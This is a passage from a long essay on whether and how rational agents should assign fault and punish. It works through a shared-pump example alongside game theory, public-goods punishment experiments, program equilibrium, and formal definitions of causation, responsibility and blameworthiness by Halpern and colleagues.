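Private information makes bargaining harder. Suppose Ann's check is equally likely to cost her 3 or 3.9, and only she knows which. The check is worth making either way, because it saves her and Ben 2 each. If Ben offers her just over 1 to make it, she accepts only if her cost is 3, so he gains nearly 1 half the time. If he offers just over 1.9, she always accepts, but he gains less than 0.1. He does best with the lower offer, so half the time a worthwhile check doesn't happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under quite general conditions, no voluntary bargaining procedure can completely avoid losses like this without an outside subsidy.

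Fault-finding would not help much here, since a court could not see Ann's costs either. A price would work better, such as making anyone who visibly skips a check pay the other party 2. A check then saves Ann 2 directly and spares her the payment of 2, so she checks if it costs her less than 4, which is when she should check.

Charging a price for each skipped check also works when nobody can verify the excuses. In some seasons Ben's back hurts so badly that a check would cost him 10, but Ann cannot tell a real backache from a pretended one. If she excuses him whenever he complains, he will complain every season. If he has to pay her 2 for each skip, he will check when he is well and skip when he is not, and she never has to judge whether he is telling the truth. He pays even when he was right to stay in bed. A friend might find this heartless, but Ben may prefer it to a partnership in which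 Ann believes none of his excuses.

### Agents who make mistakes

So far, Ann has worked out that Ben checked because she knows what is in his interest and that he always acts on it. Shavell lists several reasons why courts do find people negligent. Courts misjudge how much care people took or should have taken, some people do not know the standard or could not afford the damages anyway, and people cannot always control their behavior perfectly. If any of these applies in Ben's case, a failure may be evidence about whether he checked.

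Ben is better off by 1 in any season when he forgets to check, just as if he had skipped the check on purpose. If Ann accepted forgetfulness as an excuse, he would have no reason to buy an alarm clock and some reason to get rid of one he already had. A rational Ann would therefore want to know whether he had taken sensible steps to remember. If the court sometimes mistakenly finds careful people negligent, however, they may, to be safe, take more care than is worthwhile.

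Ann may also need to decide whether to keep Ben as a partner. Suppose that one villager in ten is hopelessly careless and never checks, while the others always do, and that Ann checks every season herself. If the pump then fails, the probability that Ben is careless rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.36.

If it fails three seasons in a row, the probability that he is careless is 93%. She gains 1 a season with a reliable partner and loses 1 with a careless one, so she should stay with him after one failure and look for somebody else after three.

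If she could not replace him, she would want to know why he missed his checks, since an alarm clock may help if he forgets but not if he would rather stay in bed. By then she would be asking most of the questions people ask before blaming someone, but only to decide what to do about the pump.

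## Can it be rational to punish at a loss?

Suppose Ann and Ben share the pump for one season only, so threatening to stop checking in later seasons is no use. Ann decides first whether to check, and Ben sees what she did before he decides. If he skips, she can punish him by blocking the path to his field. She then loses a morning's work, worth 1, and he loses 3.

If both check, each gets 1. If Ann checks and Ben skips, she gets −1 and he gets 2. Punishing him would then leave her with −2 and him with −1. If Ann is a coherent maximiser who cares only about her own losses, she prefers −1 to −2, so she does not punish. Ben can work this out in advance, so he would skip. Ann therefore doesn't check either, and both get 0.

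If Ben were certain that Ann would punish him for letting her down, he would check, since 1 is better than −1. Ann could then safely check too, and each would get 1 without her ever having to block the path. Ann has what game theorists call a commitment problem. She would do better if she could commit in advance to an act that she will have no reason to perform when the time comes. Ben has a similar problem. He would gain if he could prove that he will check once she has, but by then skipping is worth 1 more to him.

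### Contracts and tempers

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed ways of making such commitments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One way is to change the payoffs. Ann could sign a contract to pay a neighbour 2 if Ben skips and she fails to punish him. Punishing him would then leave her better off than not punishing him, so a coherent maximiser would do it. But once Ben has skipped, Ann and the neighbour would both gain if she paid the neighbour a small sum to cancel the contract, so it works only if the neighbour refuses to renegotiate.

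Jack Hirshleifer in 1987 and Robert Frank in 1988 suggested that emotions can serve the same purpose without a contract. In Frank's example, Smith covets a briefcase worth $200 that belongs to Jones. If Smith steals it, Jones can recover it in court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. Smith will steal it if he thinks Jones cares only about money, but not if he thinks Jones would be furious enough to sue anyway. Such anger would also solve Ann's problem. Collins, in *Emotions*, applies the idea to guilt as well, which would solve Ben's problem because it can keep people from cheating and so allow others to trust them.

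Ann can be angry and still be rational in the thin sense. If hurting Ben is worth more than 1 to her once he has let her down, she maximises her expected utility by punishing him. Punishing him is a loss only by the preferences she had before he let her down. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) uses game theory to explain emotions, whereas many scholars use emotions to explain irrational behaviour.

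It is harder to say whether an agent without this taste for punishment would have reason to acquire it. Suppose Ben thinks Ann will punish him with probability *p* if he skips. After she checks, skipping is worth 2 − 3*p* to him and checking is worth 1, so he checks if *p* is at least 1/3. Ann's taste for punishment does not have to make her punish every time, but Ben has to know about it.

If Ben cannot tell hot-tempered villagers from calm ones, a temper gives Ann no advantage. When at least a third of the villagers are hot-tempered, Ben checks with every partner, so calm villagers get 1 too. When fewer than a third are, he skips with every partner, and a hot-tempered Ann who trusted him would get −2.

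A visible sign of temper could help, if it is hard to fake. Suppose one villager in ten is hot-tempered and looks it. Ben will take the look seriously only if at least a third of those who have it would really punish him. The calm villagers all have a motive to fake the look, so it works only if no more than about 22% of them can. Collins quotes President Richard Nixon on his "Madman Theory", which required only that the North Vietnamese believe he might do anything to end the war.

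*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* tested whether anger makes threats more believable. It used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A player who refuses a low offer therefore punishes the proposer at a loss. Before making an offer, proposers saw a film clip of an angry or a neutral face, along with a written demand for either half the money or 70% of it. When the demand was for 70%, they offered more if the face was angry. When it was for half, the expression made no difference, perhaps because proposers already believed the threat to refuse anything less.

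*Credible Threats* (2025) also proposes a theory in which beliefs and feelings interact. In this theory, a spoken threat can have a large effect where standard analysis predicts none.

### Unfair threats

The angry face helped people who wanted more than an equal share, and Ann could use her temper the same way. Suppose she stays in bed and lets Ben know she will punish him if he stays in bed too. He gets −1 if he checks alone and −3 if he stays in bed and she punishes him, so he checks and she gets 2. If a self-interested Ann could choose any disposition to punish and make it visible, she would choose this one over punishing Ben only when he lets her down.

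Resentment is more limited, since Ann could hardly feel wronged by Ben for skipping a check she had skipped herself. But a coherent maximiser has no reason to prefer a threat that depends on fault to one that doesn't, unless other people resist unfair threats. Ben might be known never to check alone, whatever the consequences for him. If Ann can see this before she settles on her own disposition, an unfair threat gains her nothing, and she does best to threaten to punish him only if she has checked herself. If each settles on a disposition before seeing the other's, both skip, she punishes him, and they end up with −1 and −3.

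Each would therefore like to commit first. A rule that both regard as fair might let them avoid this contest by giving them an obvious outcome to settle on. Fault would then matter to them as a way to coordinate, like a convention about which side of the road to drive on. An unfair rule would work just as well if each expected the other to follow it.

### Would carrying out the threat be rational?

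David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. His main example, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), was cooperation. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate, even when cheating would pay better. If Ben is known to be a constrained maximiser, Ann checks, and he checks in return and gets 1. If he is known to take every advantage, she doesn't, and he gets 0. Gauthier allowed that people can misread one another. Ann gains 1 if she is right to trust Ben and loses 1 if she is wrong, so she will check if he is more likely than not to be trustworthy.

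Gauthier had already applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence in 1984. He argued that if it is rational for a country to intend to retaliate because the intention is likely to prevent an attack, then it is also rational to retaliate if the attack comes anyway. Suppose Ben still skips with probability *e* even though he knows Ann will punish him. If she trusts him and punishes him when he skips, her expected payoff is (1 − e) × 1 − e × 2 = 1 − 3e, which is better than 0 if he skips less than a third of the time. On Gauthier's view, she should then adopt the disposition to punish and stick to it.

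Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He adapted an example of Schelling's in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber can see that threats will no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but if the man then tells the robber to go ahead and kill his children, he is acting irrationally. Similarly, it can be rational for Ann to turn herself into someone who punishes, even though actually punishing Ben is a mistake.

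Gauthier later moved closer to this conclusion about threats, though not about cooperation. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he asked whether carrying out a plan leaves an agent better off than she would have been without the plan. Ben passes this test when he checks in return for Ann's check, because he gets 1 instead of the 0 he would have got if she had not trusted him. If Ann's threat fails and she carries it out, she gets −2, whereas without the threat she would have stayed in bed and got 0. So by this test, a rational Ben can be trustworthy, but a rational Ann will not carry out a one-off threat that has failed.

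Some decision theorists would still side with the earlier Gauthier. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that an agent would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. If a policy of punishing would have been good enough at deterring people like Ben, the theory implies that Ann should punish him even after it has failed to deter him. Ordinary decision theory considers only what she can still affect, so it supports Parfit's view that she should not punish him at a loss.

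Parfit and the earlier Gauthier differ less in practice than they seem to. Both think Ann should become a punisher if she can do so visibly, but they disagree about whether she makes a mistake when she punishes. That disagreement matters for an agent that is never supposed to make mistakes. A coherent maximiser can escape the problem by changing its ends. If Ann makes herself want people who let her down to suffer, then by her own standards she has most reason to punish Ben. She also wouldn't want to change back after he skips, because that would mean letting him off.

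A fully reasons-responsive Ann can't do this so easily, because wanting Ben to suffer does not give her a good reason to make him suffer. Once he has skipped, punishing him destroys 4 in total, and in a single season it can't deter him from anything else. She might have a reason if he deserved to suffer, but if the sceptics about desert are right, she would need some other reason, such as protecting his next partner. Without one she would not punish, and anyone who understood her would know that her threats were empty. However, if she minds Ben's losses as much as her own, she checks the pump whatever he does and doesn't need threats.

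### Agents that can read each other

Ben has to guess Ann's temper from her face, but he could read a computer program line by line. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that chooses for them, with the text of the other player's program as input. Suppose Ann and Ben go back to choosing at the same time, and Ann submits the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, check; otherwise, skip."

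If Ben submits the same program, both check and each gets 1. If he submits any other program, her program skips and he gets at most 0. So neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once and nobody enforces anything. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain roughly the same outcomes in a single game that the folk theorem allows patient players in a repeated game, including unfair ones.

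Ann loses nothing by carrying out the threat in this program, since skipping is better for her anyway. But a program could also punish at a loss. In the game where Ben moves second, Ann could submit one that checks and then blocks his path if he skips. She has done nothing irrational, because she chose the program when it was likely to get her 1, and it blocks him without her having to decide again.

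One extra space in Ben's version of Tennenholtz's program would make the two programs different, and both would skip. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a more robust program. It checks unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that action. Two such programs do not simulate each other forever, because at every step there is a chance ε that one of them checks without simulating.

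The pump shows why Ben can't exploit this program. Ann's check is worth 2 to him, and his own costs him a net 1. If his program checks with probability *r*, Ann's checks with probability ε + (1 − ε)r, so he gets

2(ε + (1 − ε)r) − r = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

As long as ε is less than 1/2, he does best with r = 1, which means always checking.

All of this depends on Ben knowing that the program he reads is the one that will run, and that Ann can't interrupt it. If she can switch it off after he skips, she has the same commitment problem as before.

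### Experiments with costly punishment

Ordinary people cannot read one another's programs, yet they often punish at a loss. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who ran the best-known experiments, explained in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) that selfish players would never punish in a game played once. But they found that people who could punish each other contributed between 50% and 95% of their money.

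In another study, published in 2002, 240 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every token contributed paid each member 0.4 tokens, so it cost the contributor 0.6 but produced 1.6 for the group. In six of the rounds, students could also spend a token to take three tokens away from another member. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice.

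Punishers in this experiment were in the same position as Ann after Ben has skipped, since any improvement in the target's behavior would benefit only strangers. Nevertheless, 84% of the students punished at least once. In about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and declined when it was not.

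The students may have punished free riders to teach them a lesson for the benefit of their next group. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested this by not telling people how much they had been punished until the session was over, so that punishment could not change their behavior during it. According to *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, people punished about as much anyway, which suggests that they wanted to punish for its own sake, or at least did so out of habit.

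Anger seems to be part of the explanation. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites experiments in which people punished more when they were made angry, and one in which anger triggered the punishment, rather than the perception of unfairness alone. It also reports that people punish less if they can tell the other person how they feel. This is a problem for the claim that anger commits people to punish, since a free rider who expects only an angry message has less to fear.

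The message may have some effect, though. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) cites *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues) as evidence that signs of disapproval can raise contributions even when they cost the target no money.

People may also be less willing to punish on behalf of others than some experiments suggest. In a common design, one player decides how much money to give to another, and a bystander can pay to punish stinginess. Many bystanders do, but *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) lists five features of the design that might make them punish more often than they otherwise would.

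### Does punishing pay?

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues reported on 104 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2 in one version and 3 in another. Defecting took 1 from the partner. Some participants could also pay 1 to make the partner lose 4.

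This option raised the rate of cooperation from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second, but it did not significantly change average payoffs. Participants who punished more earned less, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. Successful players also responded differently when a partner defected, so their earnings were not just a matter of luck in their partners. They tended to defect in return, while unsuccessful players tended to punish, which sometimes provoked retaliation.

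These results count against punishing when withdrawing cooperation is an option, as it is for partners who will meet again. They are weaker evidence about commitment, because the players were anonymous and changed partners after each interaction, so nobody could know in advance that a partner was inclined to punish. Punishers took the full loss from punishing without gaining the reputation that was supposed to make it worthwhile.

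The effect of punishment on the group also depends heavily on the rules. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game, including the size of the group, the number of rounds and the price of punishing. In the first wave of experiments, allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything.

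A second wave repeated 20 new pairs of games, with and without punishment, 8 to 12 times each. The average loss was smaller than in the first wave and not quite statistically significant. Punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 under some rules and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under others. The most useful predictor of its effect was whether group members could talk to one another. A general claim that punishment raises or lowers efficiency is therefore likely to be wrong for many groups.

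Groups that can both reward and punish may do better than groups that can do neither. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2006 experiment with 84 participants, who could choose between the two kinds of group. In five of seven European laboratories, most people ended up in the groups with sanctions and earned more there on average. In the other two, the effects were weaker but in the same direction. Since members could both reward and punish, the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from punishment.

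### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann and colleagues ran nearly the same game as Fehr and Gächter with 1,120 students in 16 cities, but kept each group together for ten rounds. Many participants punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, where participants punished generous contributors about as much as free riders.

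Allowing punishment raised average contributions in Melbourne from 4.9 to 14.1 tokens out of 20. In Muscat, average contributions barely changed, going from 10.0 to 9.9 tokens. Five of the 16 cities showed no significant change. Contributions were lower in cities with more punishment of cooperators, and such punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law and norms against things like tax evasion were weaker. Comparisons between student groups cannot establish that these conditions caused the difference.

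Revenge is one likely motive, because people who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round. Some may also have wanted to dominate others, or disliked people whose generosity made them look bad. A willingness to punish at a loss therefore does not guarantee that people will punish only those at fault. The commitment argument does not guarantee this for ideal agents either, as Ann's unfair threat shows.

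None of these experiments can establish what perfectly rational agents would do, because the participants had human tempers and habits. But they suggest how a self-interested maximiser should behave among people. In Boston, each participant spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Suppose the maximiser keeps all 20 of its tokens while the other three members contribute all of theirs. It gains 12 tokens by not contributing, but if the others each punish it at that average rate, it loses about 25 (3 × 2.74 × 3).

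It would therefore contribute but leave the punishing to the others, which economists call second-order free riding. Elster (2005) counts the power of punishment to overcome this problem among the lessons of Fehr's work, but the people in those experiments were willing to pay to punish. If everyone in a group were an anonymous maximiser who cared only about tokens and would never meet the others again, nobody would pay to take tokens from a free rider, and everyone would keep their 20.

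## How would a rational agent measure fault?

Punishment does little for cooperation when it falls on people who cooperated, as it often did in Muscat and Athens. Basing sanctions on fault requires working out who caused a harm and what they could reasonably have done instead. Since about 2000, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to do this with formulas, partly so that machines could use them. The formulas are useful, but they need inputs that an agent cannot get from being coherent alone.

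### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

A simple way to test whether one event caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. The test fails in an example of Ned Hall's. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so according to the test her throw was not a cause. Billy's throw wasn't one either, so by this test neither of them seems to have broken the bottle.

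Philosophers distinguish this kind of counterfactual dependence from *actual causation*, which concerns what produced the event. In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that lets us change some of the facts before applying the test. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw, so her throw is a cause. But this could also make Billy's throw a cause, because the shattering would have depended on his throw if Suzy had not thrown.

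Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), explain how to avoid this. If a model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws look alike, and both are causes. A better model also records whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it, and his throw would be a cause only if it were enough to break the bottle with that fact held fixed, which it isn't.

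The verdict therefore depends on the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two very similar models can give different verdicts and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the world, as they already do in court.

The definition is also still in dispute. Suppose A loads B's gun but B does not fire it, and C kills a prisoner with a different gun. A's loading was clearly not a cause of the death. But if C fired only because B did not, a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the loading part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, thinks this is a mistake. His alternative builds on an older test from legal theory called NESS,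 which requires a cause to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that the cause must belong to a set of actual conditions that guaranteed the outcome and would not have guaranteed it without that cause. The loading belongs to no such set because B never fired the gun.

### Eleven votes to none

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made any difference, but it would be odd to say that none of the voters had anything to do with the result. Chockler and Halpern give each voter a *degree of responsibility* of

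1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's act becomes decisive. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides to make the vote 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5 to begin with, every member of the majority was already decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five who voted the other way have 0. These numbers are not shares of a total, since the six winning voters have 6 between them.

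The degree of responsibility does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the average of the degrees of responsibility the agent might have, weighted by how likely the agent considered each one before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

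The pump shows how much can depend on the model. Suppose that neither Ann nor Ben checks it, and each expects the other not to. One possible explanation of the failure rates is that some seasons are harder on the pump than others. In 40% of seasons a single check would save it, in another 40% it would take both checks, in 10% it fails whatever they do, and in 10% it survives whatever they do. When a single check would have been enough, Ann's skip is decisive, and her degree of responsibility is 1. When it would have taken both, Ben would have to check before her skip made a difference, so her degree is 1/2. Her degree of blame is

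0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6.

The pump might instead have the separate seal and valve from the earlier example, which produce the same failure rates. Ann's skip then raises the chance that her seal fails from 5% to 45%, so it causes a failure in 40% of seasons and is decisive each time. She has nothing to do with the valve, so her degree of blame is 0.4.

Ann can ignore this difference when deciding whether to check, because her check lowers the chance of failure by 0.4 either way. But to work out how much to blame herself or Ben on this measure, she has to know how the pump works as well as how often it fails.

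### What the alternative would have cost

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave what else a person could have done out of their definitions. They point out that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that we can't tell whether he acted wrongly without considering his alternatives. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) take into account the alternatives and what the person would have to give up to choose them. In their example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies, but few people would blame Bob.

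To find the *degree of blameworthiness* of an act for some harm, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare it with each alternative. They multiply the amount by which the act raised the probability of the harm by

(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

and take the highest result. If the act did not raise the probability, or the alternative was no more costly, the amount in question counts as zero. N is a number greater than the cost of the most expensive alternative, and the larger it is, the less a high cost excuses anyone.

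Suppose Ben checks the pump but Ann skips her check. Skipping it raises the probability of a failure from 0.1 to 0.5, and doing it would have cost her 3. If N is 10, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.4 × (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.28. If N is 4, it is 0.4 × (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.1. If N is very large, it is almost 0.4.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the weight given to cost "somewhat subjective", and coherence does not settle it. Ann and Ben could agree on every fact about the pump and both be coherent maximisers, yet she could put her blameworthiness at 0.1 while he puts it at 0.28. A fully reasons-responsive agent might do better, because N partly expresses how much Ann ought to give up for Ben's sake, which is a moral question. Such an agent would presumably set N higher when more is at stake. The size of the harm does not appear anywhere else in the formula, so for a given N, Ann's blameworthiness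 is the same whether a failure costs Ben 5 or kills him.

A positive number does not mean that anyone did wrong, either. Suppose a check costs 6 and Ann has made no promise. The check would save her and Ben only 4 in total, so she has good reason to skip it, but with N at 10 the formula still gives her 0.4 × (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.16. Under Learned Hand's test for negligence, if we count the savings to everyone, she would not be negligent for skipping any check that cost more than 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in the trolley problem. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy in their sense for that one death, although most people think it is reasonable to divert it. We therefore have to decide whether Ann should have checked before we can find fault with her, and the formula can only help us measure how serious her failure was.

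The formula also ignores why Ann skipped the check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act been unable to affect it. Ann would have stayed in bed even if her check could not affect the pump, so she did not intend the pump to fail. If Carl loosens the seal to ruin her harvest, he intends the failure, because he would not have loosened the seal if doing so could not affect the pump. A rational agent has good reason to record this difference even if Carl raises the chance of failure by the same 0.4. If Ann buys a better seal, her laziness becomes harmless, but Carl will look for another way to damage the pump.

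### Which beliefs count?

The probabilities in these formulas have to come from someone's beliefs. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. Relative to what the doctor believed, his degree of blame is zero. But if the danger was well documented, a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he should have had, he is greatly to blame. A third option is to use what he believes after the death. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs.

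We can't determine which beliefs the doctor ought to have had from coherence alone. His beliefs might fit together perfectly, and he might even have chosen rationally not to read about the drug if he cared more about his free evening than about his patients. We could apply the formula to that earlier choice and ask how much reading would have reduced the danger, and what he would have had to give up to do it. This is often a better question, because it concerns something he could have done. But we would again have to decide what he should have believed then about the value of reading. In practice, a judge has to stop going back to earlier choices at some point and rely on a standard of what a reasonable doctor finds out.

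If the agents all knew that the others were rational, some of these problems would disappear, but not all. If Ann knows what evidence Ben had and that he drew the right conclusions from it, she can work out what he believed. But she still has to decide how much evidence he should have gathered.

### Dividing blame in a group

Sometimes a group causes harm even though no member made a difference alone. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly believes that ten others very probably will, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. Because each fisherman could have done little to prevent this alone, the individual formula gives each a degree of blameworthiness close to zero, even though together they caused the fish to die out.

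Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the group's blame by how far its members could have reduced the danger if they had coordinated, and how great a burden coordinating would have been. If the fishermen had no common language, they might have been able to do very little. If they could easily have agreed on a system of fines, the group is much more blameworthy. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide this blame among the members.

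They divide a group's blame using the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley invented in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose a tree falls across the channel that feeds the pump, and it takes both Ann and Ben to move it. Each stays at home, rightly certain that the other will too. Neither could have moved the tree alone, so the earlier formula gives each of them 0. Together they certainly could have, so if we ignore the cost, the group's blame is 1. To find the shares, we add people to the group one at a time and see how much each person increases the group's blame. Whoever comes first adds 0 and whoever comes second adds 1, so averaged over both orders, Ann and Ben each get 1/2. If Carl is also at home but is too weak to help, he adds nothing in any order and gets 0.

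Friedenberg and Halpern justify this method with three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, they must not depend on people's names, and a person who adds more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

Their own example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees it would be better for the bill to pass, but members may benefit from voting against it, for instance because of their constituents. Five vote no, and the bill fails. The first member thought each of the others was 60% likely to vote yes. She also believed that each member who joined in applying social pressure, at a cost of 100, would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by five percentage points. Changing her vote would have cost her another 2,000. Given these beliefs,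 the group's blame is about 0.390 and her share is 0.073.

Friedenberg and Halpern then change one belief, cost or vote at a time:

| | Group's blame | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| **First member** | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| **Changing her vote costs only 500** | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| **Pressure adds only three points per person** | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| **Others are only 40% likely to vote yes** | 0.560 | 0.125 |
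| **She votes yes** | 0.157 | 0.022 |

A member who could easily have changed her vote has less of an excuse, and one who voted yes is to blame only for not putting pressure on the others. The third row is more surprising, because a member's share of the blame goes up when pressure works less well. The group then has fewer good options and is less to blame, but her own vote matters more.

Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so we can't add up the shares in the last column. Under the first member's beliefs, the other six split the remaining 0.317 equally because she thought they were all alike, though two of them in fact voted for the bill. Anyone who wanted to use the shares to sanction the members would first need to decide whose beliefs to base them on.

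The requirement that shares add up is also open to doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern mention David Cooper's comparison of group responsibility to a delicious stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than from a fixed amount in each. In some cases, courts can make any one of several wrongdoers pay for the whole loss and leave that person to recover money from the others. This ensures that the victim gets paid, but does not show that the wrongdoers were equally to blame.

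### Taking part in what would have happened anyway

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, ask whether each person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, and do not divide blame between people. Two snipers shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The first sniper knew that the second was certain to shoot, so he could not have saved the man. Braham and van Hees still hold him responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the causes of the death.

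In their theory, a person is responsible for an outcome if the person's act was a cause of it by the NESS test and a reasonable alternative had a higher *avoidance potential*. An act's avoidance potential is the number of situations in which it would not contribute to the outcome, counting only those that could arise if the others chose rationally. The alternative must be reasonable because we should not blame a driver who hands over his car at gunpoint, even if the thief uses it in a bank robbery. A herdsman who helps to ruin a common pasture is responsible if he could have kept fewer cows, but not if keeping fewer would have starved his family.

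Braham and van Hees use the theory to answer Philip Pettit's argument that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. In Pettit's example, three workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They agree to buy it only if majorities find that there is a serious danger, that the device works and that they can afford the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three get a majority and the pay cut goes through, although every worker is against it. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have avoided contributing by voting no on all three claims. Whether the workers are responsible therefore depends on whether it would have been acceptable to vote dishonestly, which Pettit does not settle.

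Beckers thinks avoiding a contribution to a harm should matter less than avoiding the harm itself. He imagines two assassins who each have a switch connected to a bomb. The first assassin's switch always sets off the bomb, and the second's sets it off only if the first switch is off. If the first switch is on and the second is off, a spare detonator fires as well. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn her switch on. By turning on his own, he raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But he lowers the chance that he will *cause* one from 0.6 to 0.4, because if her switch is on, leaving his off would help fire the spare detonator. A rule that required him only to avoid being a cause would excuse him for making the explosion certain.

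Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives every member of a firing squad a blameworthiness of zero if each is certain that the others will shoot. Beckers finds this unacceptable. He proposes that people should first make the harm as unlikely as possible and then, among the options that do this equally well, choose the one least likely to make them a cause of it. He combines these two aims into a degree of responsibility, but the weight on the second is another number that he does not specify.

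A coherent maximiser that cares only whether the prisoner lives would see no point in Beckers's second step, since the prisoner dies either way. It might still want a system of sanctions to include the step. If being certain that the others will shoot were an excuse, people could kill with impunity by doing it in large enough groups. If each marksman instead expects a penalty for taking part, each has a reason to refuse, and none can be certain that the others will shoot.

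### How people measure fault

Human judgments match these formulas in some respects. In a case Beckers discusses, two assassins shoot, and either bullet would be enough to kill the victim. One assassin reliably shoots and the other almost never does. The reliable one expected to be shooting alone, so as far as he knew, the victim's life depended on him, while the other expected the victim to die anyway. By Beckers's measure, the reliable assassin is more responsible, and Beckers cites experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which people judged similar cases the same way. When an outcome required both acts, people in the experiments held whoever had acted unusually more responsible, as his measure also implies.

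People do worse at ignoring outcomes when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five studies in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambling. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. In some versions the man lived, and in others he died. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, but they still rated decisions as better thought out, or the people who made them as more competent, when things turned out well. Most also said outcomes should not affect such ratings.

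The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Each saw both outcomes, so some remembered their earlier rating and gave it again. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 692 people recruited online, who each saw only one outcome, and found the same bias.

It is sometimes rational to use outcomes as evidence of fault. When Ann did not know whether Ben was careless, a single pump failure rightly raised her estimate from 10% to 36%. But the students in Baron and Hershey's study already had the surgeon's information, so they had nothing to infer from the outcome. A perfectly rational agent would have given the surgeon the same rating whether or not the patient died. Many people would blame him more if the patient died, and this is one of the cases of moral luck that puzzled Nagel.

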